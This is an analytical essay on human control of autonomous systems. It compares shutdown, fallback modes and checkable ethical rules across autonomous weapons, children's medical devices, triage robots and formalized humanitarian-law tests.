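The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons relies more on proper decisions to use a weapon than on the ability to stop it. Designers must allow the people in charge of the weapon to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level may differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon and does not require manual control, so a commander could exercise all of it before launch.

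Other parts of the directive are easier to check. The interface must show operators the system's status and which actions they need to perform themselves, and it must include clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The armed service must certify that operators have the necessary training. Tests before fielding must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. An assurance team could write a goal for each of these requirements, but would still have to argue that meeting them all amounts to an "appropriate" level of judgment.

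The directive also incorporates the department's AI principles. The governable principle requires AI systems to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate" if they show unintended behavior. It does not require a person to be able to do this at every moment, so a weapon that detected its own fault and disengaged might comply. It also does not clearly cover a weapon that does what its commander intended but breaks the law. A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would require that human operators have a way to stop "unintended or illegal behavior".

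Public statements have described the directive as both stricter and weaker than its text. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". In the Congressional Research Service's terms, a person "in the loop" selects the targets, a person "on the loop" can halt an attack, and a weapon with the human "out of the loop" needs neither kind of human involvement. The directive allows all three. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in early March that a January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment, but the Congressional Research Service still listed that requirement as part of the directive later that month.

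The presidential memorandum gave the department until September 3, 2026 to update the directive. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the department met the deadline or what, if anything, it changed. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, because the secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons.

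CSIS wanted the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because a definition limited to drones and munitions misses where the decision to strike is made. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favored updating the definitions. Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. He was less worried about the update than about the lack of a law that makes human judgment central to the use of force.

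The rules may soon apply to many more weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

### Stopping an attack on a set area

The first premise fits poorly with the weapon that searches an area for military vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the main reasons to build such weapons is to operate where an enemy has disrupted communications. Nobody can send a command to stop in those conditions, so the premise is false in one of the main situations the weapon is built for.

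A working link helps, but perhaps not much. Suppose the weapon starts its dive 1,000 meters from a truck and flies at 50 meters per second. The operator has 20 seconds to notice that the truck belongs to a farmer, decide to intervene and send the command. That might be enough time for an operator watching one weapon, but probably not for one watching a dozen.

Most of the control therefore has to come before launch. A commander who expects refugees on the road at dusk can set the weapon to finish by four o'clock. The directive's rule about time and area lets that decision take effect without a radio link, but it does not protect refugees who arrive before four.

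The second premise is more plausible here. Aborting the attack spares whoever is in the truck, and the army can often try again later. But an abort in the last second of the dive might only move the explosion from the road to a nearby house. The designers need to establish the latest moment at which aborting still reduces the danger, and have the system alert the operator when it has passed.

An enemy can also exploit a weapon that breaks off its attack whenever it loses its link. A cheap jammer will then protect a whole column of tanks, and commanders will press the engineers to remove the feature. The directive leaves room for this. In its glossary, minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives, not "never engaging targets". An army might reasonably decide that the weapon should continue without a link, within the limits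 set before launch. But then it can't also claim in the assurance case that an operator can stop the weapon.

The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A stop command therefore needs proof that it came from an authorized person. This requirement makes it harder for an enemy to switch a weapon off, but checking the proof takes time, and a lost code could leave an authorized person unable to intervene.

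### Stopping a ship's defenses

Suppose a frigate's radar first detects a missile flying just above the waves 25 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second it will arrive in about 83 seconds, and at 900 meters per second in about 28. The ship has to fire well before the missile arrives. A sailor may have time to cancel one engagement, but could not properly check a dozen missiles arriving together.

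The directive exempts supervised guns at occupied bases from senior review. It also exempts a crewed ship's defenses, as long as they select only materiel targets, such as missiles. The requirement for human judgment still applies. Supervision means the operator can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

Switching off a warship's defenses does not put its crew in a safe state. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby. Human control also failed to prevent a disaster a year later, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter, and the captain had authorized the shot.

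The two death tolls can serve as rough stakes for a decision about whether to hold fire. If p is the probability that an unidentified object is an airliner rather than a missile, holding fire is expected to cost fewer lives when

290p > 37(1 − p)

or when p is above about 11%. This assumes that the ship's fire would destroy either one, that a missile would otherwise get through, and that all lives count equally. A sailor could hardly estimate p that precisely in half a minute. Still, the calculation explains why a default of stopping can't be right for every ship. Near a busy air route p may be high, but in open ocean during a missile attack it may be almost zero. Ramos, who rejects autonomous weapons for close ground combat, accepts that they may work in the open ocean and structured airspace.

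The Senate bill makes a similar concession. It would exempt supervised systems that intercept urgent attacks from its requirements on human control. It would also exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. The bill is intended to strengthen human oversight, but it allows that a supervised weapon could be more dangerous than an unsupervised one.

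### Fallback modes for children's devices

In this respect, the oxygen controller is more like the ship's gun than like the weapon that hunts for trucks, because switching it off puts the person it protects at risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something about the patient and automatically adjust treatment in response. It advises manufacturers to plan fallback modes, which are simpler ways of operating that the device can switch to when automatic control is no longer safe, for example after it loses a sensor signal.

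Every fallback mode is a guess about what the child will need while nobody is adjusting the treatment. Here are some options for the oxygen controller and for the automated insulin pump:

| Fallback | When it helps | When it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Give room air (FiO2 of 0.21) | The infant no longer needs extra oxygen | The infant still needs it, as most of these infants do |
| Hold the last FiO2 | Her needs are steady | The controller had just made a large temporary change |
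| Return to an FiO2 set by staff | The setting is recent | Her lungs have changed since then |
| Stop insulin | The child's blood sugar is falling | The pause lasts for hours |
| Give insulin at a preset rate | It is an ordinary day | She is ill or has just played football |

Holding FiO2 steady when a sensor comes loose, as in the example assurance case near the start, can give an infant too much oxygen. Suppose an infant who normally needs an FiO2 of 0.30 stops breathing for a few seconds. The controller raises FiO2 to 0.60, and her sensor comes loose just then. She starts breathing again, but the controller keeps giving her twice the oxygen she needs until someone replaces the sensor. Returning to her average FiO2 over the previous hour would be better in this case, though worse if her lungs had suddenly deteriorated.

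Whether it is safe to switch off an insulin pump depends on how long it stays off. Some pumps pause delivery when they predict low blood sugar, which can cause a seizure or unconsciousness. But a child with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, and pump users usually have no long-acting insulin in their bodies. If the pause continues for several hours, acids called ketones can build up in the child's blood and become life-threatening. "Insulin off" may therefore be a safe state for an hour after dinner but a dangerous one overnight. A manufacturer that claims a safe state should specify how long it stays safe and for which patients.

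### Alarms and handover to staff

A fallback mode usually gives a person time to take over. Suppose the oxygen controller waits 10 seconds to confirm that it has lost the signal. The nurse then needs 20 seconds to make another infant safe, 15 to reach the bedside and 20 to work out what has happened. The total is 65 seconds, slightly longer than the 60-second episodes of low oxygen that researchers have linked to death and disability. A well-chosen fallback keeps the infant's oxygen acceptable for several minutes, which increases T in the earlier inequality. Without one, the hospital would be relying on the nurse to be close by, even though it may have bought the controller because she is often elsewhere.

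Besides reporting that the sensor is lost, the alarm needs to show the nurse the current FiO2, the value before the last change, and whether the controller is still adjusting it. Otherwise she might replace the sensor and walk away, believing that automatic control has resumed when the device is still holding a fixed value. The FDA is also concerned that staff may rely too heavily on automation and lose track of the patient's condition. Nurses who rarely adjust oxygen by hand may get slower at it, so a handover time that the manufacturer measured in the controller's first month may be too optimistic three years later. A hospital could check this with drills.

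Handover is harder at home. If the 12-year-old's pump loses its sensor at three in the morning, she will be asleep. The alarm may have to go to her parents' phones, and the fallback has to remain safe until one of them wakes up. She also needs some control of the pump, but perhaps should not be able to silence every alarm that embarrasses her in class. A general rule that "a human can stop the system" would be met even if a younger child or her brother could switch the pump off by accident, so a younger child's pump should have a lock to prevent this.

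### Additions to a general shutdown rule

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* in THE Journal. The code requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The company was not yet using the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

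Both sectors could adopt the requirement that a model accept shutdown, as long as it does not automatically extend to everything the model operates. If a nurse shuts down a model that sets a ventilator's oxygen concentration (FiO2), the model should not resist, but the ventilator should keep running under a simpler controller or at a fixed setting. A ship's captain should also be able to switch off automatic firing while leaving the radar and the gun on. Whether the crew is then adequately protected depends on having enough trained sailors awake to operate the gun themselves.

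Evidence that the model will comply with a shutdown command does not provide the details specific to each system. For a child's device, the hospital or manufacturer has to add a fallback mode for each likely failure, evidence of how long that mode is safe, and the name or role of the person who will take over within that time. For a weapon, the army has to specify who may stop it, how the weapon recognizes that person's command, the latest moment at which stopping helps, and what happens to the warhead. For a defensive weapon, it also has to specify who is in danger while the weapon is off.

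The rule about failing a task transfers more easily. If the weapon finds no tanks in its area, it should abandon the task rather than search outside that area. If the oxygen controller reaches the highest FiO2 that the staff allow and SpO2 is still too low, it should stay at that limit and alert them. The army may lose an opportunity, but the infant is still short of oxygen, so the hospital also has to show that somebody will respond quickly.

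## Turning values into rules that can be checked

Nobody can test whether a hospital responds "quickly" until a team decides who must respond, to what, and within how many seconds. Most values need several such decisions before they can appear as properties in an assurance case.

### From a value to a requirement

In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) describes a three-level hierarchy. At the top are values, the most general descriptions of what is desirable. Below them, norms specify what respecting a value means in a particular context, and design requirements turn those norms into something engineers can build and test.

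Delft Design for Values (2018) gives the example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. A requirement under that norm is at least 450 square centimeters of floor per hen, less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, but a hen with that much room may still be miserable.

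Before writing norms, a team has to define the value. Van de Poel distinguishes three ideas of privacy, and each would lead to a different insulin pump for the 12-year-old. If privacy means secrecy, the pump should collect little data and delete it soon. If it means control, she needs a screen where she can choose who sees her readings and change her choice later. If it means sharing information only where appropriate, the designers must decide in advance what her doctor, her parents and her school should each receive.

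A team can also read the hierarchy upward, by asking what each requirement is for. Suppose the weapon's specification includes a minimum image resolution. If that requirement is meant to protect civilians, the team should check whether farm trucks and military trucks look different at that resolution.

### The five stages of SLEEC

Researchers at York and elsewhere have developed a language and tools for writing these requirements as social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into five stages and illustrates them with a home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta and can call the emergency services after a fall or a fire.

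The team starts by listing the robot's capabilities. Some are events, such as a fall or a call for help, and others are measures the robot can read when needed, such as whether the person agrees to a call. Capabilities and norms affect each other. A camera that can detect a fall can also film somebody undressing, which creates a privacy problem. A duty to help a sick person means the robot needs a way to reach a caregiver.

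The second stage is elicitation. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators, developers and users choose the principles that matter and find a proxy for each one, meaning something the robot can act on that stands in for the principle. They then match the proxy to a capability. For this robot, the person's assent stands in for autonomy, and voice recognition detects the assent. The result is a set of rules in this form:

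```
when [event] and [condition] then [response] within [time]
unless [exception] then [other response]
```

The condition, time limit and exception are optional. If a rule has several exceptions and more than one is true, the last of those decides the response. Here are two of the robot's rules, with the names shortened:

```
R2  when SmokeAlarm then CallForHelp within 2 minutes
R3  when Fall then CallForHelp within 4 minutes
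    unless (not assents) then not CallForHelp within 4 minutes
```

Under R3, the robot normally has four minutes to call for help after a fall. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes. Both rules look reasonable, and a committee could easily approve them.

In the third stage, software checks the rules for faults before anyone builds them into the robot. The SLEEC-TK toolkit compares rules in pairs to find conflicts, where no robot could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set together. The team gives it a list of things that must never happen and a list of things the robot must remain able to do. The tool can detect that the rules are too weak to prevent something on the first list, or so strict that they block something on the second.

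SLEEC-TK finds a conflict between R2 and R3. Suppose the person falls at noon and refuses help, so R3 forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, R2 requires a call by 12:03, and the robot has to break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at 12:03, the robot can wait until 12:04 and still meet R2's 12:05 deadline. The rules conflict only when the alarm sounds within about two minutes after the fall, which an ordinary test could easily miss.

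Calinescu and colleagues remove the conflict by shortening the ban on calling from four minutes to one, so that it always ends before the deadline for the smoke alarm. Even when there is no fire, somebody who refuses help can now count on only one minute without a call. The team could have kept the four-minute ban and let the smoke alarm override it, which would have given more weight to the refusal. Either change would remove the conflict, so the software can't determine which is better.

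LEGOS-SLEEC finds a more serious fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, and R3 treats the lack of assent as a refusal. The robot must therefore leave an unconscious person on the floor for four minutes without calling anyone, and R3 does not require a call afterward. The logic of the rule is sound, but its proxy for autonomy fails because the person's silence doesn't express a choice. The repaired rule adds a measure of whether the person responds:

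```
R3' when Fall then CallForHelp within 4 minutes
    unless ((not assents) and responsive)
    then not CallForHelp within 1 minute
```

The robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction, so the team has to return to the first stage. Under the new rule, a deaf person who doesn't notice the question may still get an ambulance she didn't want, but this is a much less serious mistake than leaving an unconscious person on the floor.

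In the fourth stage, implementation, engineers connect each event and measure to real sensors and include examples of obeying and breaking the rules in the robot's training data. They also add guardrails, separate checks that block forbidden actions while the robot is running. If the emergency procedure changes, for instance, a team can change a guardrail without retraining the whole robot.

In the last stage, a model checker checks a model of the robot against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot finishes its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker finds a run in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot doesn't call for help until five minutes later. The engineers get the exact sequence of events that breaks R3, which is more useful than an unexplained test failure.

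Failure at any stage can end the project. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling it a good outcome if the team cannot agree on the rules or build the capabilities the rules require.

### Where the rules stop

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, rely more on enforcement while the system is running. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation center, and a separate program that makes the robot follow them. When a patient stops exercising, the robot normally waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement, and if it has already done that, it asks what the patient wants. If the exercise causes a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse. This exception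 overrides the others because it comes last in the list.

The program added negligible delay. But De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software, outside the SLEEC rules. Proving that the robot obeys all nine rules would therefore not cover the most dangerous cases. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives such rules a precise logical form that standard solvers can run, also calls for an ethical review of the entire system.

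A team can also lose track of the values behind its rules. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, record which value and goal each rule serves, so that a team can trace a conflict back to its source. They tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. If the patient switches to partial tracking while the system is monitoring her outdoors, one rule ends the monitoring and another requires it to continue, so the controller gets stuck. From the record, the team can see that consent conflicts with the purpose of the device.

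People then have to negotiate trade-offs between values. Silva Junior and colleagues separate "hard" constraints such as safety, which nobody may trade away, from "soft" values such as autonomy and privacy, which can give way in some contexts. A hospital and an army could both use this division, but they would probably disagree about which values are hard and which are soft.

### Two triage rules

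Triage means sorting injured people by urgency when there are too many to treat at once. It is a good test of rule checking because the adult and pediatric rules differ over who is beyond help. After an explosion, for example, a robot might go from one casualty to the next, examine each one and attach a colored tag.

Many American responders use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) for adults. A pocket card, IAVOAD's *START Triage* (2022), classes people who can walk as minor cases. Anyone who does not breathe after a head tilt to open the airway is tagged "deceased", and the card does not call for a pulse check first. The others need immediate care if they are unconscious, breathe more than 30 times a minute, have poor circulation or cannot follow simple commands; otherwise they can wait.

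Lou Romig developed the pediatric version, JumpSTART, at the children's hospital in Miami in 1995, according to the US health department page *JumpSTART Pediatric Triage Algorithm*. If a child has a pulse but does not breathe after the responder opens the airway, the responder gives five rescue breaths. A child who then starts to breathe needs immediate care. The medical reference site FPnotebook lists a child as "expectant", meaning beyond help, if she has no pulse or does not start breathing after the rescue breaths.

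The difference has a medical reason. When a child's heart stops, the cause is probably a failure of breathing, so pediatric resuscitation starts with rescue breaths, as *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrests in children* explains. A child whose heart is still beating may need only air. Protocols differ in the details. San Mateo County Emergency Medical Services' *MCI Triage* (2018), in a version effective July 2026, puts adults and children on one chart and calls for two breaths instead of five.

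In the SLEEC language, the two rules might look like this:

```
Adult
A1  when AirwayOpened then TagImmediate
    unless (not breathing) then TagBeyondHelp

Child
C1  when AirwayOpened then TagImmediate
    unless (not breathing) then TagBeyondHelp
    unless ((not breathing) and pulse) then GiveRescueBreaths
C2  when RescueBreathsGiven then TagImmediate
    unless (not breathing) then TagBeyondHelp
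```

Suppose engineers give the robot only the adult rule, A1, and a model checker proves that the robot obeys it in every possible run. The robot then reaches a six-year-old who has an open airway and a pulse but isn't breathing. It tags her as beyond help and moves on, although a few breaths might have saved her. The proof is correct, and it guarantees this outcome because any other response would break A1. If the robot were designed to give her rescue breaths, the checker would report it as faulty.

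LEGOS-SLEEC could detect the problem if someone listed "a child with a pulse gets no rescue breaths" among the things that must never happen. But a team that knew enough to list this would probably have written the right rule already. The practical safeguard is to have a pediatric emergency doctor read the rules, which SLEEC's plain wording makes much easier.

The order of the exceptions matters too. If a programmer swapped the two "unless" lines in C1, the robot would again tag the six-year-old as beyond help, because both exceptions apply to her and the later one takes precedence. The instruction to give rescue breaths would still be in the file, so someone reading it quickly might miss the mistake.

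A robot that carried both sets of rules would have to decide who counts as a child. JumpSTART is for children under eight, while a British pediatric tool covers those under 12, and the robot would have to guess ages from appearance. If it treated a small adult as a child, it would spend a few rescue breaths and some time, but if it treated a child as an adult, the child may die. A cautious team would therefore have the robot use the pediatric rule whenever it was unsure, although each delay would make the next casualty wait longer.

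### Evidence about the rules, and military priorities

A well-written pediatric rule can still perform badly. *Paediatric major incident triage* (Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues, 2021) applied 11 triage tools to the records of 4,962 injured children in England and Wales and measured how many of those who needed urgent treatment each tool would have identified. Among children under four, the pediatric JumpSTART identified 28.5% and the adult START identified 59.6%. One likely reason is that healthy infants often breathe more than 30 times a minute, so START marks many young children as urgent whether or not they are.

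The Battlefield Casualty Drills Triage Sieve, which British soldiers use for adult casualties, was the best tool overall. It found 75.7% of the urgent cases among children under 16, and Malik and colleagues recommend that it replace the British pediatric tool. Knowing which sector each tool came from would not have been enough to predict this result.

However, the study provides little evidence about rescue breaths. It left out children who died before reaching a hospital, and the researchers applied the tools to old records, so no child received breaths because of JumpSTART. They also excluded about two-thirds of the available patients because of missing data, and only five of the remaining children had blast injuries. Combining the military tool's better detection of urgent cases with JumpSTART's rescue breaths would be reasonable, but the combination would need testing. *Management of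 mass casualty incidents*, a 2025 update of a clinical guideline, still calls the evidence in this field unsatisfactory.

Military triage can also have a different purpose. Civilian responders try to save as many lives as they can, whereas an army under attack may want to treat first the soldiers who can return to the fight soonest. In an often-repeated story from the Second World War, scarce penicillin went to soldiers with venereal disease ahead of those with infected wounds because they would be fit for duty sooner. The rule is easy to write:

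```
M1  when MedicFree then TreatMostUrgent
    unless troopsNeeded then TreatSoonestFit
```

The software would not flag M1. A lawyer would object, because the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. M1 would also put every injured child last whenever the exception applied, since a child has no duty to return to. A team borrowing a military triage program for a town would need to look for this kind of exception.

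### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The weapon has to follow rules that were written for human commanders, chiefly three principles in Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also requires legal reviews of new weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) presents all three as duties that apply to each attack:

- Distinction: attackers must tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
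- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and must cancel the attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less.

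*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which sets out a legal benchmark for language models, notes that the protocol's definition of an attack covers violence against an adversary "whether in offence or defence". A defensive purpose therefore does not by itself exempt a weapon.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed one of the best-known ways to build such rules into a weapon. His "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast, is a separate program that sits between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon, and can block the shot.

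The governor holds two lists of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the mission's orders, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. Obligations come from the orders alone, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys. The robot may fire only if it has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation requires the attack.

The program then searches for the combination of weapon and release point that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The amount of harm it allows depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 it allows no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, and at level 5 a high amount.

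Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a bomb release point that would spare both buildings, but the blast could still kill the people in the taxi.

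The taxi example shows how much the program depends on human input. Whether those deaths were acceptable depended on the convoy's importance level, which people had set before the mission. If an officer changed it to 5, the same program would accept far more civilian deaths without breaking any of its rules. The values in the scale were hypothetical, and a commander could not use the program to check whether they were right. People also supplied the mission area, the obligations, the damage estimates for each weapon and the certainty needed to identify a target.

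*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises the human operator before the mission. This is a sensible addition because so many of the decisions are made at that stage.

The governor also depends on the robot recognizing its targets accurately. Arkin concedes that this is hard even for humans in the confusion of battle, but expects that robots may eventually do better. The governor can't compensate for poor recognition, so it would permit an attack on a farmer's truck if the recognition software labeled the truck as military with high confidence.

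### Legal tests as formulas

A Dutch group of legal and computing researchers built its model around the steps that commanders already follow when they choose targets. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, start with two quantities for each possible attack: the military advantage (MA) and the incidental harm to civilians (IH). An attack is proportionate if

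IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. For minimization, they choose the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. For the rule about similar targets, they compare attacks with about the same advantage and choose the one with less harm.

A lawyer would want to consider that the ratio can favor the attack expected to kill more civilians. Suppose one attack would destroy a single tank with an expected 0.1 civilian deaths, and another would destroy ten tanks with an expected 0.5. If every tank is worth the same, the ratios are 0.1 and 0.05, so the formula selects the second attack. A commander might defend this choice because the other nine tanks matter. But "minimize civilian harm" sounds like an instruction to choose the attack with fewer expected civilian deaths, whereas the formula minimizes expected civilian deaths per tank.

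*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) develops the model further. One part of the system uses sensors and possibly machine learning to list the available attacks and to predict and score their results. A separate part applies the legal tests as explicit rules, so that investigators can see which tests an attack passed or failed. To allow for uncertainty, the system multiplies the score of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. If an attack has an 80% chance of hurting nobody and a 20% chance of killing five civilians, the expected harm is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 death.

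This later paper replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being, which rises as harm falls. In its printed form, the test passes an attack if

MA ≤ p × well-being

which gets the effect of military advantage backward. With p = 1 and a well-being score of 6, an attack with an advantage of 5 would pass and one with an advantage of 9 would fail, though both do the same harm to civilians. This is probably a slip, since the earlier formula has the right form. But a programmer could copy the printed version, and a model checker would confirm that the weapon followed it perfectly.

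Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the system can already recognize unlawful targets. They say the main difficulty is scoring advantage and harm, rather than the tests themselves. All commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but they may disagree about whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with civilians inside. If enemy leaders were meeting in either building, reasonable commanders could decide differently, and the law would accept any reasonable decision.

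A commander could do the scoring for each attack, or the system could use a formula or learn from examples that people have scored. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether the people who score training examples exercise human control over the weapon. The scorers' influence would be indirect at best, because they would never see the place being attacked.

*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental check of a formal model of this kind. Such experiments can show that the tests work on the scores they receive, but officers can disagree about those scores. Suppose p is 0.3 and the expected harm is one death. An officer who scores the advantage at 4 gets a ratio of 0.25 and may attack, while one who scores it at 3 gets 0.33 and may not. The formula helps by making their disagreement visible, but it doesn't show which officer is right.

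### Three kinds of limit

These examples fail for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

| Limit | Weapon | Children's care | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can state the whole rule | Every way a crew might show that it is surrendering | What is in a child's best interests | Narrow the system's task and leave the rest to a person |
| The system cannot sense the facts | Whether the soldiers in a truck are too badly wounded to fight | Whether a child under rubble has a pulse | A better sensor or a cautious default |
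| People disagree about the rule | How many civilian deaths would be excessive | How long to respect a child's refusal | A named person or body that decides and gives reasons |

Some rules are hard to state completely because their meaning depends on context. Schieman (2024) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that the laws of war are hard for a machine to follow because they contain many different kinds of rules, their words vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. A team can write "do not attack anyone who is waving a white flag", but tank crews also surrender by climbing out with their hands up or turning their turret backward. Adding these cases improves the rule but does not complete it. A child's best interests are also hard to define in a complete rule, which is why courts hear such cases one at a time.

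Restricting where the system operates may avoid the problem. Kwik and colleagues point out that the tests for civilian harm no longer apply if a weapon operates only where there are no civilians. That makes the remaining rules much easier to write, but the approach works only if the weapon stays within such areas.

Other rules, such as "attack only military vehicles," are clear, but the system lacks the facts to apply them. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the area and ten are military. The weapon recognizes 90% of the military vehicles and mistakes only 1% of the civilian ones for military. It will label nine military vehicles correctly and about ten civilian vehicles wrongly, so more than half of the vehicles it attacks will be civilian. A proof that it attacks only vehicles it labels as military would still be correct. Better sensors could reduce these errors, or a rule that keeps the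 weapon away from roads with heavy civilian traffic could.

Better sensors do not resolve disagreements about values. Van de Poel distinguishes disputes about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means, and which requirement should express it. The dispute over the truck's crew is about relevance, since some people would leave the crew's lives out of the calculation. Two pediatricians who disagree about whether a home robot should wait one minute or four after a child refuses help probably share values and differ only about the requirement. Evidence about how quickly injured children get worse may settle their disagreement, but no experiment will determine the right value of p.

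People can sometimes agree on a requirement without agreeing on the reasons for it. A general who wants to save ammunition and a lawyer who wants to protect civilians could both support a rule that the weapon breaks off an attack when its target identification is uncertain. But Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful participants and neglect everyone else. The farmer is unlikely to have a say in the weapon's rules, but a 12-year-old can tell designers herself how long she wants a home robot to wait.

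## Automatic oxygen control for casualties and preterm infants

Combat medics and neonatal nurses could both use a machine that automatically adjusts a patient's oxygen, and researchers have tested such machines on injured adults and preterm infants. These trials come closest to a real test of a shared methodology. The test is an easy one because both devices exist to help the patient. If the two settings need different requirements even here, neither set is likely to suit a weapon.

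### The control loop

Oxygen controllers for casualties and preterm infants both compare SpO2 with a target range and adjust the oxygen. Some devices change FiO2, while others change the flow through a mask or a tube under the nose. The patient's blood oxygen responds after a delay, and the sensor measures the change. This is a closed loop because the controller uses each new reading to decide the next adjustment.

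The delay makes the loop hard to tune. If the software reacts to every reading, it will increase the oxygen several times before the first increase reaches the blood, and SpO2 will overshoot. If it waits too long, the patient stays short of oxygen. An infant's SpO2 can fall within seconds when breathing stops, and it often recovers by itself. A casualty's may fall because a lung has collapsed or because the helicopter has climbed into thinner air, and it won't recover by itself. The best waiting time for one patient may therefore be wrong for the other, even if the two devices run the same program.

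### One property with different numbers

Both teams could write the main requirement in the same form:

(number of readings with L ≤ SpO2 ≤ U) / (number of readings) ≥ q

Here L and U are the ends of the target range, and q is the share of time the patient must spend inside it. The trials compare the controller with staff who adjust the oxygen by hand, rather than setting a fixed q.

The ranges in the table come from three trials. *Automated control of inspired oxygen* (2026) tested a controller on ventilated trauma and surgery patients. Douin's *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* presents SAVE-O2 AI, a trial in adults who needed extra oxygen but no ventilator. Maiwald and colleagues set the range for infants in their protocol.

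| Patients | Range | Dangers of too little oxygen | Drawbacks of too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilated adults after trauma or surgery | 92–96% | Organ damage | Possible harm, and an empty cylinder |
| Adults on low-flow oxygen | 90–96% | Organ damage | Possible harm, and an empty cylinder |
| Infants born before 28 weeks | Each hospital's choice within 87–95% | Death, disability, severe bowel disease | Damage to the retina and lungs |

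Oxygen scarcity matters far more to an army than to a neonatal ward. By one estimate, American forces in Iraq needed 90 tons of compressed oxygen a month, and oxygen equipment can make up 15–30% of what a field medical unit has to transport. In one group of hospitalized adults, holding SpO2 at 98% took more than six times as much oxygen as holding it at 90%, so an army has good reason to target the bottom of any range that is safe for the patient. A neonatal ward gets its oxygen from a pipe in the wall, so its reasons for limiting oxygen are almost all medical.

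The formula also doesn't account for how long or how deep each dip is, which matters to both teams. A patient who spends 90% of a day in range spends 144 minutes outside it. The formula gives the same score whether those minutes are 144 separate one-minute dips or a single dip of more than two hours. It also scores a reading one point below the range the same as one 20 points below. For an infant, the team would want to add a limit on the number of episodes below 80% that last longer than a minute. They could not require zero, because extra oxygen does little for an infant who isn't breathing, and a nurse may have to rub the infant's back to get her breathing again.

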